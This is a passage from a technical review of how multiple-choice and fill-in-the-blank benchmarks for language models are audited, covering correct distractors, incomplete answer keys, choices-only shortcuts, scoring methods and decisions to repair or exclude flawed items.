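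The experts found 2,266 distractors that were actually correct answers, 1,953 of them in questions from MMLU. They deleted these options and kept the questions. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options each, and 83% of the questions have all ten.

The second phase may have missed the atomic-number item because the prompt asked Gemini to solve the question and choose one answer. If Gemini chose "zero", its answer matched the key, and the experts had no reason to check "does not change". Asking Gemini to judge every option would have been more reliable, as it is with human reviewers. *BenchMarker*'s automatic checks found questions with several correct answers about twice as often in MMLU-Pro as in MMLU, which suggests that many duplicates remained.

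Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Most of this is probably because the questions are harder and guessing succeeds less often, but distractors that are actually correct also lower scores, so the drop alone is not evidence that the new options are good.

### The risk of adding a correct answer

Every added option carries some risk of being correct. If each has the same probability *p* of being correct, and the options are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* added options is correct is:

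1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one option is correct | 1 added | 3 added | 6 added | 9 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 16.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 37.0% |

A writer who is right about 98% of distractors therefore spoils about one item in nine by adding six of them.

Independence means that finding one correct distractor in an item does not make another more likely, which is rarely true. A vague stem can make several options defensible at once, and a language model that misunderstands a topic may write the same true statement in several ways. The correct distractors then cluster in fewer items. Without assuming independence, we know only that the probability of an item having at least one correct distractor lies between *p* and *n* × *p*. With six distractors at 5% each, the range is 5% to 30%.

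The MMLU-Pro figures suggest that distractors that are actually correct cluster strongly in the same questions. Questions have an average of 9.47 options, so about 5.9% of the nine planned distractors per question are missing. If these gaps were independent, about 42% of questions would be missing at least one distractor, but only 17% are, and those are missing about three each. Some options may be missing for reasons other than being correct, so this is only a rough indication. Still, a reviewer who finds one correct distractor has good reason to check the others especially carefully.

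### Borrowed options in Turkish MMLU Pro

A team can copy distractors from other questions instead of writing new ones. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) did this for 12,000 Turkish questions in 58 subject sections. Each question kept its five original options and gained five from other questions in the same section. Software collected up to 100 candidates for each question, mostly from questions on similar topics, and a language model chose five. The model had to choose five even if all the candidates were poor.

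Borrowing wrong options from other questions makes every option traceable to its source. But an option that is wrong for one question can be right for another, especially if the stem is negative. For example, if a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the key is "trout", a borrowed "eagle" would also be correct, as would any other animal that isn't a mammal.

GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of the questions with both five and ten options, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1% with the longer list. If the model had known some answers and guessed the rest, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.8 points. It got 115 questions right with five options but wrong with ten, and for 102 of these it chose a borrowed option. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions that a keyword search had marked as negative and by 5.9 points on the others. These results would be expected if many borrowed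 options were correct, though good distractors would also lead the model to choose wrong answers.

Bayram had two people review a sample of 200 questions. The reviewers had to list every defensible answer before they saw the answer key or learned which options were borrowed. This is a good design because reviewers who give only one answer can miss a second correct option.

About half of the sample had negative stems, compared with a quarter of the whole benchmark, so Bayram weighted the results to correct for the difference. After weighting, both the key and a borrowed option were defensible in 6.3% of questions in the second reviewer's records, and another 8.0% were unresolved. If all the unresolved questions also had a defensible borrowed option, the share would be 14.3%. In the first reviewer's records, the share was 15.6%.

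If the five borrowed options were independent, finding at least one correct borrowed option in 6.3% of questions would imply a 1.3% chance that each option is correct, and finding one in 14.3% would imply a 3.0% chance. A fairly low error rate per option can therefore affect a noticeable share of the test.

The reviews are less reliable than their design suggests. Both reviewers were native Turkish speakers with degrees, but not experts in each subject, and Bayram could not establish whether they had used AI tools. In one correction, a reviewer deferred to the answer key, so some of the first answers may have been given after seeing the key. A script generated the second reviewer's later ratings, in which all 1,000 borrowed options are rated valid and plausible distractors. The corrections also drew on the other reviewer's answers. Any agreement afterwards would therefore be partly circular,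 so Bayram reports no kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers.

Bayram does not recommend ranking models by their ten-option scores, or claim that these scores measure knowledge of the subjects better than the five-option scores. He also does not treat the audit percentages as error rates for the whole benchmark. He does not attribute the entire fall in accuracy to the added options, because the longer version also changed the order and letters of the original ones.

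For a future version, Bayram proposes adding fewer options, or rejecting a question if nobody can find five that are definitely wrong. In a negative question, this means checking that each added option belongs to the category the stem excludes. In the example above, every borrowed animal would have to be a mammal.

### Answering without the question

The choices-only test checks for distractors that reveal the key. A model gets the options without the stem and has to pick the answer. If it scores well above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, the options contain some information about which one is correct.

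Models shown only the answer options usually do better than guessing. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that, in 11 of 12 cases, they significantly beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer. This may be because correct and wrong options differ in style, and the paper advises writing both in the same way. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran the test on newer models that reason in writing before they answer. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, the school science benchmark, without seeing the questions.

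A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have worked out what the question was, so its success doesn't always mean the item is flawed. *BenchMarker* gives the example of an item about what belongs in a recycling bin. The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which takes no knowledge of recycling. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. In the second case, the model has used much of the knowledge that the item was meant to test.

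Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for these strategies in 180 written explanations from three models working on ARC. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose the wrong answer.

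Given these results, reviewers should be cautious about deleting an item because a model answered it correctly from the choices alone. However, the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer. The explanations passed several checks, including whether they mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but such checks cannot establish whether the reasoning produced the answer. The models may also have seen the questions during training. They probably did not recite them, since none of their guesses matched the original wording exactly, but a model could remember a question well enough to paraphrase it.

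*BenchMarker* applies this distinction in its test for shortcuts, flagging an item only if models find the answer from the options alone and guess the question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, the models succeeded without the question on 83% of items, but only 6% remained after this filter. The 6% figure may be too low, because *BenchMarker* also predicts that 47% of TruthfulQA appears online. A model that has memorised an item can recall the question, and the filter counts this as legitimate reasoning.

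The best use of the test is to find options that an expert should read again. One item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a chemical reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine (the correct answer), a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. After Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

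Their repair stops the clue from leading to the key, but the list still has an odd one out, which now leads to a wrong answer. An editor could go further and replace the bottle with an electric kettle. All four options would then be kitchen equipment that heats or cools food or drink, and only the stove would produce its heat by a chemical reaction.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that better wrong options cannot fully solve the problem, because picking an answer from a list is a different task from producing one. It proposes removing the options and having another language model compare the tested model's free answer with a recorded one. In tests on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice scoring agreed poorly with human grading of free answers, and several models' rankings changed considerably.

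The argument for removing the options is strong when the goal is to test whether a model can produce an answer. It matters less when the task is to choose between given alternatives, and questions that ask which listed statement is best make no sense without the list. Experts still need to review questions without options, since a wrong or incomplete recorded answer will cause the grading model to make errors.

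### Allowing several correct answers

If an item has two correct options, an editor can keep both and change the scoring to accept either one or require both. In the atomic-number item, where "zero" and "does not change" are both correct, deleting one of them is better than either scoring change. Accepting either would score correct answers fairly, but it would raise the success rate of blind guessing from 10% to 20%. Requiring both would test whether a model can match phrases that mean the same thing.

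Asking for all correct answers makes more sense when there really are several. A news article can be about both politics and business, so accepting only one of those labels would be arbitrary. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,604 "select all that apply" (SATA) questions from existing collections of labelled texts, including news stories, legal documents and biomedical papers. Every question has at least two correct answers, and the distractors are other labels picked at random. Three people reviewed the questions, and the team dropped any on which the three could not all agree.

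Questions with several correct options need more than one measure. Suppose the correct options are A, C and D, and a model chooses A and C. Its precision (the share of its choices that are correct) is 100%, but its recall (the share of the correct options that it chose) is 67%. Under exact match, which requires all the correct options and no others, it scores zero.

Of the 27 models that Xu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 had the best exact-match score, 41.8%. Its precision was 87.5% and its recall 81.2%, so it was usually close to the full answer. Most models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B chose about one too few per question on average. Almost 90% of its choices were correct, but its exact-match score was only 17.9%. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

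Part of the difficulty was judging how many options to choose. When the researchers told three of the models how many answers were correct, their average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have become too adapted to questions with one right answer. A low exact-match score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge of the subject, so a test of this kind should also report precision and recall.

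When a model must select every correct option and no others, blind guessing almost never works, since ten options can form 1,013 different sets of two or more. But this format also makes reviewers' mistakes more harmful. If the key marks a correct option as wrong in an ordinary single-answer question, a model loses the point only if it chooses that option. Under exact match, every model that finds the full set of correct options loses the point. If reviewers judge 98% of options correctly and their mistakes are independent, only about 82% of ten-option questions will have a completely correct key.

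Best-answer items should keep a single answer. Asking for every possible diagnosis, for example, would not test whether a doctor can pick the most likely one. For questions of everyday judgement, such as how Ash feels after passing the test, Balepur and colleagues suggest asking models to explain their choice and giving partial credit for a good argument. This would be fairer to a model that chose "proud", but someone would have to decide what counts as a good argument.

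## Verifying fill-in-the-blank questions

The answer key for a fill-in-the-blank question is harder to check than a list of options. The key may omit a correct answer, and a reviewer has to think of that answer to notice that it is missing.

### Missing answers and wrong answers

The acceptable set contains all the answers that correctly fill a blank. An omission is a valid answer missing from the key, and an over-inclusion is an invalid answer listed in it. Precision and recall can describe a key as well as a model's choices. A key's precision is the share of its answers that are valid, so over-inclusions lower it. Its recall is the share of all valid answers that it lists, so omissions lower it.

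Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared how people and language models completed 3,085 sentences missing their last word. At least 100 people had completed each sentence. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____", the five most common human answers were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp.

Suppose a draft key lists hive, swarm, bee and sting. "Sting" is an over-inclusion, because people get a sting but don't encounter one. Suppose also that the acceptable answers are the five common ones and "colony", which one of the models suggested. Three of the four listed answers are acceptable, so precision is 75%. The key contains three of the six acceptable answers, so recall is 50%. Deleting "sting" raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 50%.

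Even 50% overstates the key's recall, because "hornet", "beehive" and "beekeeper" also fit. A reviewer can calculate the key's precision by judging the answers in it. Calculating recall requires the complete set of acceptable answers, and a reviewer who had that set could use it as the key.

Leaving a valid answer off the answer key changes scores only if some test takers give that answer. If 12% of the models taking a test write "nest", leaving it out lowers the average score on the item by 12 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on finding the valid answers that test takers are likely to give.

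### Why reviewers miss omissions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, argue that even a reviewer with perfect judgement cannot confirm that a key is complete by reading it. A reviewer who always knows whether a given word fits, but considers only the words in the key, will approve the key "hive, swarm, bee" whether or not "nest" is also valid. If "nest" is valid, someone has to think of it to notice that it is missing. If reviewers only delete answers, further rounds can raise precision but never recall.

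The team tested language models as reviewers on 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They added two wrong words to some keys and removed two valid words from others. Two versions of the model Qwen2.5 caught 71% and 86% of the added words, but restored only 10% and 15% of the removed ones. The largest version restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that had nothing missing. (Some of those additions may have been valid, since WordNet is itself incomplete.)

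They then gave GPT-5.1 a task with a known complete answer. It saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key listing the words that satisfied the rule, sometimes with words removed. It restored removed words 64% of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys, so much of its apparent success may have come from a tendency to add words whether or not any were missing. People may do better than these models, but they also have to think of a missing answer before they can add it.

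If a rule defines which answers are acceptable, the answer key should contain that rule instead of a list of answers. When three versions of Qwen2.5 listed the words that satisfied a rule, they scored between 0.26 and 0.48 on a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. When they wrote the rule as a short program, they scored at least 0.98, though the prompt had given them the rule and they only had to restate it. A rule would work for a blank that asks for any even number between 20 and 60, but no rule will produce all the things that a man who hates bees might fear encountering.

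### Key errors in a production system

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write English questions for American schools. Ten models wrote the study's 43,227 items, and a commercial program, also based on a language model, graded them. In the final run, 96.5% of 3,778 fill-in items passed, compared with 99.1% of 2,644 multiple-choice items. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports the same pass rates from the same items and grades, so it is not independent confirmation.

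Of the fill-in items, 2,586 failed. The grading program attributed 349 errors to the answer key, 316 of them omissions and 33 over-inclusions, which account for only a small part of the failures. In a sample of 150 failed fill-in items, more than a third had the wrong difficulty label, often because a test taker could guess the word from a familiar phrase. Answer-key errors therefore don't fully explain the lower pass rate for fill-in items.

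Three other language models reviewed 100 items of each kind without seeing the original verdicts.

| Judge | Multiple-choice items accepted | Fill-in items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading program | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |

All four accepted fewer fill-in items, although the difference is too small to mean much for the original program and Qwen3. Missing answers were also the main reason for rejecting fill-in items that had passed the original program, accounting for 12 of GPT-5.1's 13 rejections and 18 of Gemini's 31.

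The individual verdicts are open to doubt. When the original program graded items again, it repeated only 25% of its rejections of fill-in items, compared with 41–42% for the formats with listed options. It also rejected about 4% of the fill-in items it had previously passed, so a previously rejected item was about six times as likely to be rejected as a previously passed one. GPT-5.1 also tended to add words to keys that were already complete, which suggests that some of the reported omissions are not real.

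The ratio of about ten to one may also reflect the instructions given to the models that wrote the items. In a small audit of twelfth-grade items, over-inclusions fell from eight to three and omissions rose from two to four after the team told the models to accept only standard academic terms. People writing keys under other instructions could make a different mix of errors. Neither study reports a check by human experts, so the ratio is best read as a sign that omissions were more common than over-inclusions in this system.

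### Checking a blank step by step

The reviewer should complete the blank before seeing the answer key, for the same reason as with multiple-choice items. The reviewer should then put each listed answer into the sentence and reread the whole passage. In the school system, a model does a similar check and deletes any answer that changes the meaning, tone or part of speech. The model then names three to five words that an expert might write and adds those that fit.

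One person's ideas are rarely enough, so the team should also ask other people to fill in the blank independently. The team needs more people to catch rarer answers. If a share *s* of people would give an answer, the chance that none of *n* people gives it is (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share who would give the answer | Chance of missing it with 10 people | With 40 people | With 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% | Less than 0.1% |
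| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 37% |

Forty people will usually find any answer that one person in ten would give. The number of answers that occur only once is a rough guide to how many more there are. If 100 people complete a blank and eight of the words come from one person each, about 8% of further responses will probably be new words. (This is the Good–Turing estimate from statistics.)

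People may still fill in a blank differently from the models that will take the test. In experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, a small, old model ranked the most common human answer first only 28% of the time. Newer models may be closer to people, but it still makes sense to run several models on the blank and have an expert read every answer that doesn't match the key.

Someone needs to judge each new answer before it goes into the key. When a blank tests natural wording, many people giving the same answer is good evidence that it fits. But the most popular answer to a factual blank can be wrong. For example, plenty of people will complete "The capital of Australia is ____" with "Sydney".

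If valid new answers keep turning up, the editor can narrow the context. Adding "of them" after the blank in the bee sentence would exclude bee, wasp, hornet and beekeeper, but swarm, hive, nest and colony would still fit. A new sentence could ask for the name of a group of bees that leaves its hive to found a new colony (a "swarm"). However, that would test vocabulary, while the original tests whether someone can continue a sentence sensibly. If that was the purpose, it is better to list some options or drop the blank. Giving the first letter is a smaller change, though "s____" would still allow "spider", which one of the models wrote.

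The team also has to decide how to treat different forms of the same answer. The instructions should state how many words to write and whether spelling counts. The answer key should normally accept British and American spellings and differences in capitalization and hyphenation. If the blank follows "a", a plural answer such as "bees" is ungrammatical, but whether it loses the point should depend on if the item tests grammar or only meaning.

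The rules for the school system require each listed answer to have the form the instructions ask for. Any variant mentioned in the explanation must also be in the key. If the test taker must choose from a displayed word bank, every answer in the key must come from it. Chen and colleagues write that breaking this last requirement was the most common fatal error until they added the rule.

The last step is to test the scoring program. The team runs it on answers known to be correct, including ones with an extra space, a capital letter or a full stop, and then on answers known to be wrong. A program that looks for the key anywhere in the response would accept "beer" when the key is "bee". A strict program might reject "Swarm." because of the capital and the full stop.

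*Judging Is Not Enumerating* gives some evidence for testing with known-correct answers, though it comes from programming tasks. Language models wrote test suites, programs that check whether other programs work. Most models' suites rejected 58–92% of correct solutions. After the researchers discarded every suite that failed a standard correct solution, the remaining suites rejected at most about 5% of the other correct solutions. But only 5–39% of suites survived, depending on the model. The team can usually keep a fill-in-the-blank item that fails such a test by adding the missing form to the key or fixing the grading program.

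### LAMBADA and exact matching

A team can avoid most of this work by keeping only blanks for which people agree on one word. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) did this in *The LAMBADA dataset* for a test of whether models can follow a story. Each item is a passage from an unpublished novel with its last word missing. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

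The researchers first used four simple language models to remove passages with easily predictable endings. The remaining passages went through three checks by paid members of the public:

1. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the exact missing word.
2. If that guess was right, a second person had to do the same.
3. If the second guess was also right, up to ten more people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage entered the test only if all of them failed.

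The first check removed 84–86% of the passages, the second another 6–7%, and the third 3–5%. About one passage in 25 survived, leaving 10,022 in the final test at an average cost of $1.24 each. None of the models the researchers tried in 2016 got more than 1% right, though that result is now only of historical interest.

The first two checks remove most blanks with many good answers. If each reader has a probability *q* of writing the original word, a passage passes both checks with probability *q*². That is 81% when *q* is 90% and 1% when *q* is 10%. But if two answers are equally natural, *q* may be about 50%, and about a quarter of such passages will pass.

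At least one passage in LAMBADA seems to have more than one correct answer. The narrator sits under a tree with toast, fruit and cold water, which "almost made up for the lack of ____". The answer key has "coffee", so a model that writes "tea" gets no credit, even though "tea" fits just as well.

Paperno and colleagues considered including passages for which readers gave synonyms or other plausible words. They decided against it because it is hard to determine which other words fit, and doing so for the more than 200,000 passages in the first check would have been too expensive. Exact matching also makes answers easy to score.

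Requiring people to agree on an exact word strongly favors some kinds of words over others. In LAMBADA, 48% of the missing words are names and 37% are common nouns, while only 7.7% are verbs. The missing word also appears earlier in the passage in more than 80% of the items, compared with less than 15% of the passages that people saw in the first check. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can keep track of the people and things in a story, but weaker evidence that it can follow events or choose a suitable adverb, because few blanks that test those abilities survived.

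### Options written by teachers

Listing options is another way to limit the acceptable answers. In *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2017) criticised LAMBADA for not listing options, since more than one word can fit a blank. Their dataset, CLOTH, has 99,433 questions on 7,131 passages from English exams for Chinese school students. Teachers chose which words to remove and wrote three wrong options for each.

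Xie and colleagues say that each question has one best answer, although several may seem correct. In one passage, a secretary finds flowers on her desk and looks for something to put them in. The options are vase, room, glass and bottle. A glass or a bottle would hold flowers, so both would be acceptable if the question had no options. Here "vase" is the best answer, partly because the next paragraph mentions "the vase". The reviewer has to compare only four words, but also has to read beyond the sentence with the blank.

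Their data cleaning dealt mainly with copying errors. They deleted questions that needed a picture and removed duplicates, which made up half of the passages. One website stored its answers as images, so they read these with two text-recognition programs and discarded any question where the results differed. Comparing the two results catches copying errors with little effort, but it can't reveal a mistake by the teacher who wrote the answer key.

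Online workers answered 85.9% of a sample of 3,000 questions correctly. Some of the other 14% were surely careless mistakes, and others may have come from questions with two good answers. To tell these apart, an expert would have to read the questions to which several workers gave the same wrong answer.

Test makers still use this format. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes whole sentences from United Nations reports and uses GPT-4 to write distractors that are related in meaning but do not fit the context. Two trained annotators had to approve each item. Such a test almost has to list the options, because nobody could write down every sentence that would fill the gap.

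### HellaSwag and GoldenSwag

The same is true of tests that ask how a description continues. In an item from *HellaSwag* (2019), a benchmark of everyday reasoning, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. In the correct ending, he picks up a razor and starts to shave. In the wrong endings, he scrubs the floor with a towel, wipes someone's face, or eats on a ladder.

According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), the test's makers took the openings and correct endings from video descriptions and the how-to website WikiHow. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and an automatic filter selected ones that seemed plausible to a language model but were meant to be nonsense to people. Human reviewers then checked the items. The makers wanted a test on which people would score about 95% and the models of the time less than 50%.

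Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in the public validation set. It flagged 8.0% as having several correct endings, 1.1% as having a wrong key, and 85.1% as having at least one utterly implausible wrong ending, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". On a sample of items, Gemini agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But they gave Gemini the key, so it may have accepted some wrong keys.

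The faults make the test easier to pass for the wrong reasons. The model Qwen 2.5 32B answered about 84% of the full items correctly, and still got about 62% right when given only the choices. Memorised items could explain part of the choices-only score, but the researchers attribute most of it to faults in the test.

GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, made by deleting faulty items instead of repairing them. Deletion is quick, but it can remove most of a test when faults are as common as they are in HellaSwag. For example, deleting every item with an implausible ending would leave only about 1,500 of the 10,042. Filtering also leaves the wording of the remaining items unchanged, and *BenchMarker* found many writing errors in GoldenSwag.

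### Scoring by the probability of the answer

Researchers can get a model's choice among listed answers in two ways, which *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls lettered scoring and cloze scoring. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In cloze scoring, the researcher adds one option at a time to the question and calculates the probability the model assigns to that text. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Despite its name, cloze scoring doesn't require a question with a blank.

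Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the basic score for an answer *a* to a question *x* as:

ℓ(a) = Σ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, which are words or parts of words. The formula adds the logarithms of their probabilities, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. None of these logarithms is positive, so extra tokens tend to lower the total, and short answers tend to score higher. One correction is to divide ℓ(a) by the number of characters. Another is to subtract log P(a), the log-probability of the answer without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher just because they are common.

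The choice of correction can change the model's answer. Suppose a model has read the passage about Nancy up to "She looked around for a". It gives "vase" a probability of 0.10 and "glass" 0.12. Without the passage, the figures are 0.0001 for "vase" and 0.002 for the more common word "glass". (All four numbers are invented.)

| Score | "vase" | "glass" | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.30 | −2.12 | glass |
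| Divided by number of characters | −0.58 | −0.42 | glass |
| Minus log-probability without the passage | 6.91 | 4.09 | vase |

A blank in the middle of a text needs a slightly different method, because the words after it also matter. For CLOTH, Xie and colleagues put each option into the blank and compared the probabilities of the resulting texts.

With cloze scoring, the model never sees the other options, so their order can't affect its choice, but it also can't compare them. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own, so reviewers should remove it or use lettered scoring. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes a more general problem. An answer's probability reflects both how good the answer is and how natural its wording is, so a correct but awkwardly worded answer can score lower than a wrong one that reads smoothly.

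Spelling, grammar and length therefore need checking even more carefully than in a test answered with letters. By this method, the small model Llama 3.2 1B got 62% of all HellaSwag items right, 65% of those with language errors in the wrong endings, and 59% of those with errors in the opening. It was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. Chizhov and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, which tends to favour long endings because later words are easier to predict. Correcting for length can thus replace an advantage for short answers with one for long answers.

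Lettered scoring lets the model compare the options, but the model has to follow the format, which is often difficult for small models. Lettered scoring also doesn't repair faulty endings. Without the openings, Qwen 2.5 32B got about 70% of HellaSwag right when it chose a numbered label, more than with cloze scoring. Another large model, OLMo 2 32B, fell from about 65% with cloze scoring to about 50% with numbered labels.

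Cloze scoring and lettered scoring can lead to different conclusions about the same models, as *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) indicates. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models with each method, and the lettered ranking was largely the reverse of the cloze ranking. The two set-ups also differed in other respects, such as length correction and averaging, so the reversal can't be attributed to the choice between text and letters alone. Across the team's experiments, cloze scoring gave more useful results for small models, while lettered scoring became competitive for larger ones.

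A team that can run both methods could also use them to choose items for review. If a strong model picks the key when it answers by letter but a different option when the options are scored by probability, an expert should check whether the key is clumsily worded or much shorter than the other options.

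## Deciding which questions to exclude

Some flawed items can't be repaired, and others would take more time to repair than the team has. After the review, someone has to decide what happens to each item. One team removed none of the flawed items it found, while another removed more than nine in ten.

### Six possible decisions

| Decision | Test |
|---|---|
| Keep | The question is clear, and the key gives the only defensible answer (or, for an open blank, all the answers that test takers are likely to give) |
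| Correct the key | The question and options are sound, but a derivation or source shows that the key is wrong |
| Rewrite | An editor can restore or add what is missing, and the item will still test the same thing |
| Withhold | The item needs a repair that nobody has made and checked yet |
| Label as uncertain | The reviewers can't tell whether the item is faulty, but a particular specialist or source might settle it |
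| Exclude | The item is irreparable |

Only items that the team has kept or finished repairing should count towards the score. This excludes withheld items that still need an editor, such as the 21 left out of BioEVAL's published scores, and uncertain items that still need evidence.

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) presents a shorter rule for questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge. The evidence must support the recorded answer, and the question must be specific enough to have only that answer. The procedure ends with the item either repaired or deleted, so it has no category for doubtful items.

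Correcting an item's answer key can change what the item tests. One problem in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic questions, describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and 28 cookies in total, then asks how many bags of cookies there are. The recorded answer is 2. Vendrow and colleagues treat this as a wrong key because the question states that there are 14 bags. But 28 divided by 14 is 2, so the writer presumably meant to ask how many cookies were in each bag. With 14 as the key, the item tests careful reading, while rewording the question would have kept it as a test of division.

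### What makes an item irreparable

A question can't be repaired if essential material is lost, if every possible repair would make it test something else, or if qualified experts can't settle the answer. In practice, whether a question appears to meet any of these conditions depends on how hard the team has tried to repair it.

Vendrow and colleagues removed an MMLU item about a parametric curve because its equations were missing, and they would have had to invent both the equations and a question about them. However, anyone who found the original exam could repair the item by copying a line or two. A team should therefore call material lost only after searching the likely sources, and should record where it looked.

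Sometimes the rest of an item shows what its writer intended. Vendrow and colleagues give an example of a contradiction from GSM8K, in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each and a man divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The model has to find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 176 with twenty stalls and 192 with ten. If the recorded answer is one of these, it shows which number of stalls the writer intended, and changing one word repairs the item.

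Other questions can't be settled however long an expert searches for the answer. In *ReSTI*, Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) revised STI-Bench, a test of 2,064 five-option questions about positions and movements in videos. They recalculated the answers from the measurements that accompany the videos, and excluded 282 questions. In 182 of these, the problem was with the object in question, such as a description that could fit several objects or measurements that might not include the right one. The other 100 had defective wording, such as a question about movement over an interval of zero seconds. Sun and colleagues note that the recorded answer to an excluded question may still be correct, even though the evidence doesn't single it out.

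In the same revision, repairing some questions turned them into new ones. Some STI-Bench questions are about how far a camera has turned. The original answers measured the angle in a vertical plane, so they included the camera's tilt. For one video this gives about −163°, while the horizontal turn is about +147°. Sun and colleagues defined the turn as horizontal and recalculated all 185 of these answers. Across the whole test, they corrected 547 answers and derived another 583 under new definitions. They report the two groups separately, which is good practice because it lets readers see how many answers depend on the new definitions.

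Disagreement among experts is the hardest exclusion condition to apply. Experts often disagree only because the question doesn't name a standard, such as a particular guideline, which an editor can add. Zhai and colleagues, who revised Humanity's Last Exam, labelled items uncertain if settling them would require non-standard assumptions, an authoritative outside source, resolving a dispute between experts, or knowledge the project lacked. Those items should stay on the uncertain list because a source or specialist may still turn up. A dispute justifies exclusion only if the wording is already clear, the experts know the subject, and they still disagree after seeing each other's reasons.

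### How much different teams remove

Two other revisions help to show the range. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark of advanced mathematics, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *GAIA-Verified*, a revised version of a test for AI assistants, corrects 9 of the 27 defective tasks and leaves out the other 18 as unsalvageable. The table compares these with STI-Bench, the IslamicTurathBench audit and 14 of the 15 platinum sets. (The last platinum set, which uses pictures, followed a different procedure.)

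| Benchmark | Repaired | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicTurathBench | 112 | 0 | 0% |
| FrontierMath | 135 | 12 | 8% |
| STI-Bench | 1,130 | 282 | 20% |
| GAIA | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| Platinum sets | 26 | 310 | 92% |

The figures are not strictly comparable. For example, Sun and colleagues also reworded some questions whose answers they kept, so their true share is below 20%. But the range, from 0% to 92%, is so wide that much of it must come from what each team was willing to repair, not just from differences between the questions.

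### Removing every badly written question

Vendrow and colleagues wanted tests on which a perfect score is possible, so that every remaining mistake is the model's. If a question was sound but its answer key was wrong, they corrected the key. They removed questions that contradicted themselves, had several plausible answers or lacked something essential, because many such questions have "no simple way to fix them".

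| Set | Questions | Removed | Keys corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Three logic sets | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| TabFact (whether a table supports a claim) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| Three simpler arithmetic sets | 442 | 21 | 3 |
| Three reading comprehension sets | 750 | 193 | 16 |

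The logic sets lost so few questions because a program generated them. Vendrow and colleagues removed 41, 66 and 86 questions from the three reading comprehension sets, which had 250 each. Many questions in these sets are so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer. When a short list was enough, they extended the answer key instead of removing the question. For a question about which actress a French voice artist dubs, they accept "Salma Hayek" as well as the recorded "Salma Hayek Pinault". Other questions could not be fixed. SQuAD2.0, one of the three sets, includes deliberately unanswerable questions, and a worker made one by changing "is" to "isn't", producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

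Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 questions from VQA v2.0, the set with pictures. Its makers had paired the images so that common biases would not help a model. To keep the test balanced, Vendrow and colleagues rejected both members of a pair if either was ambiguous, which removed some sound questions.

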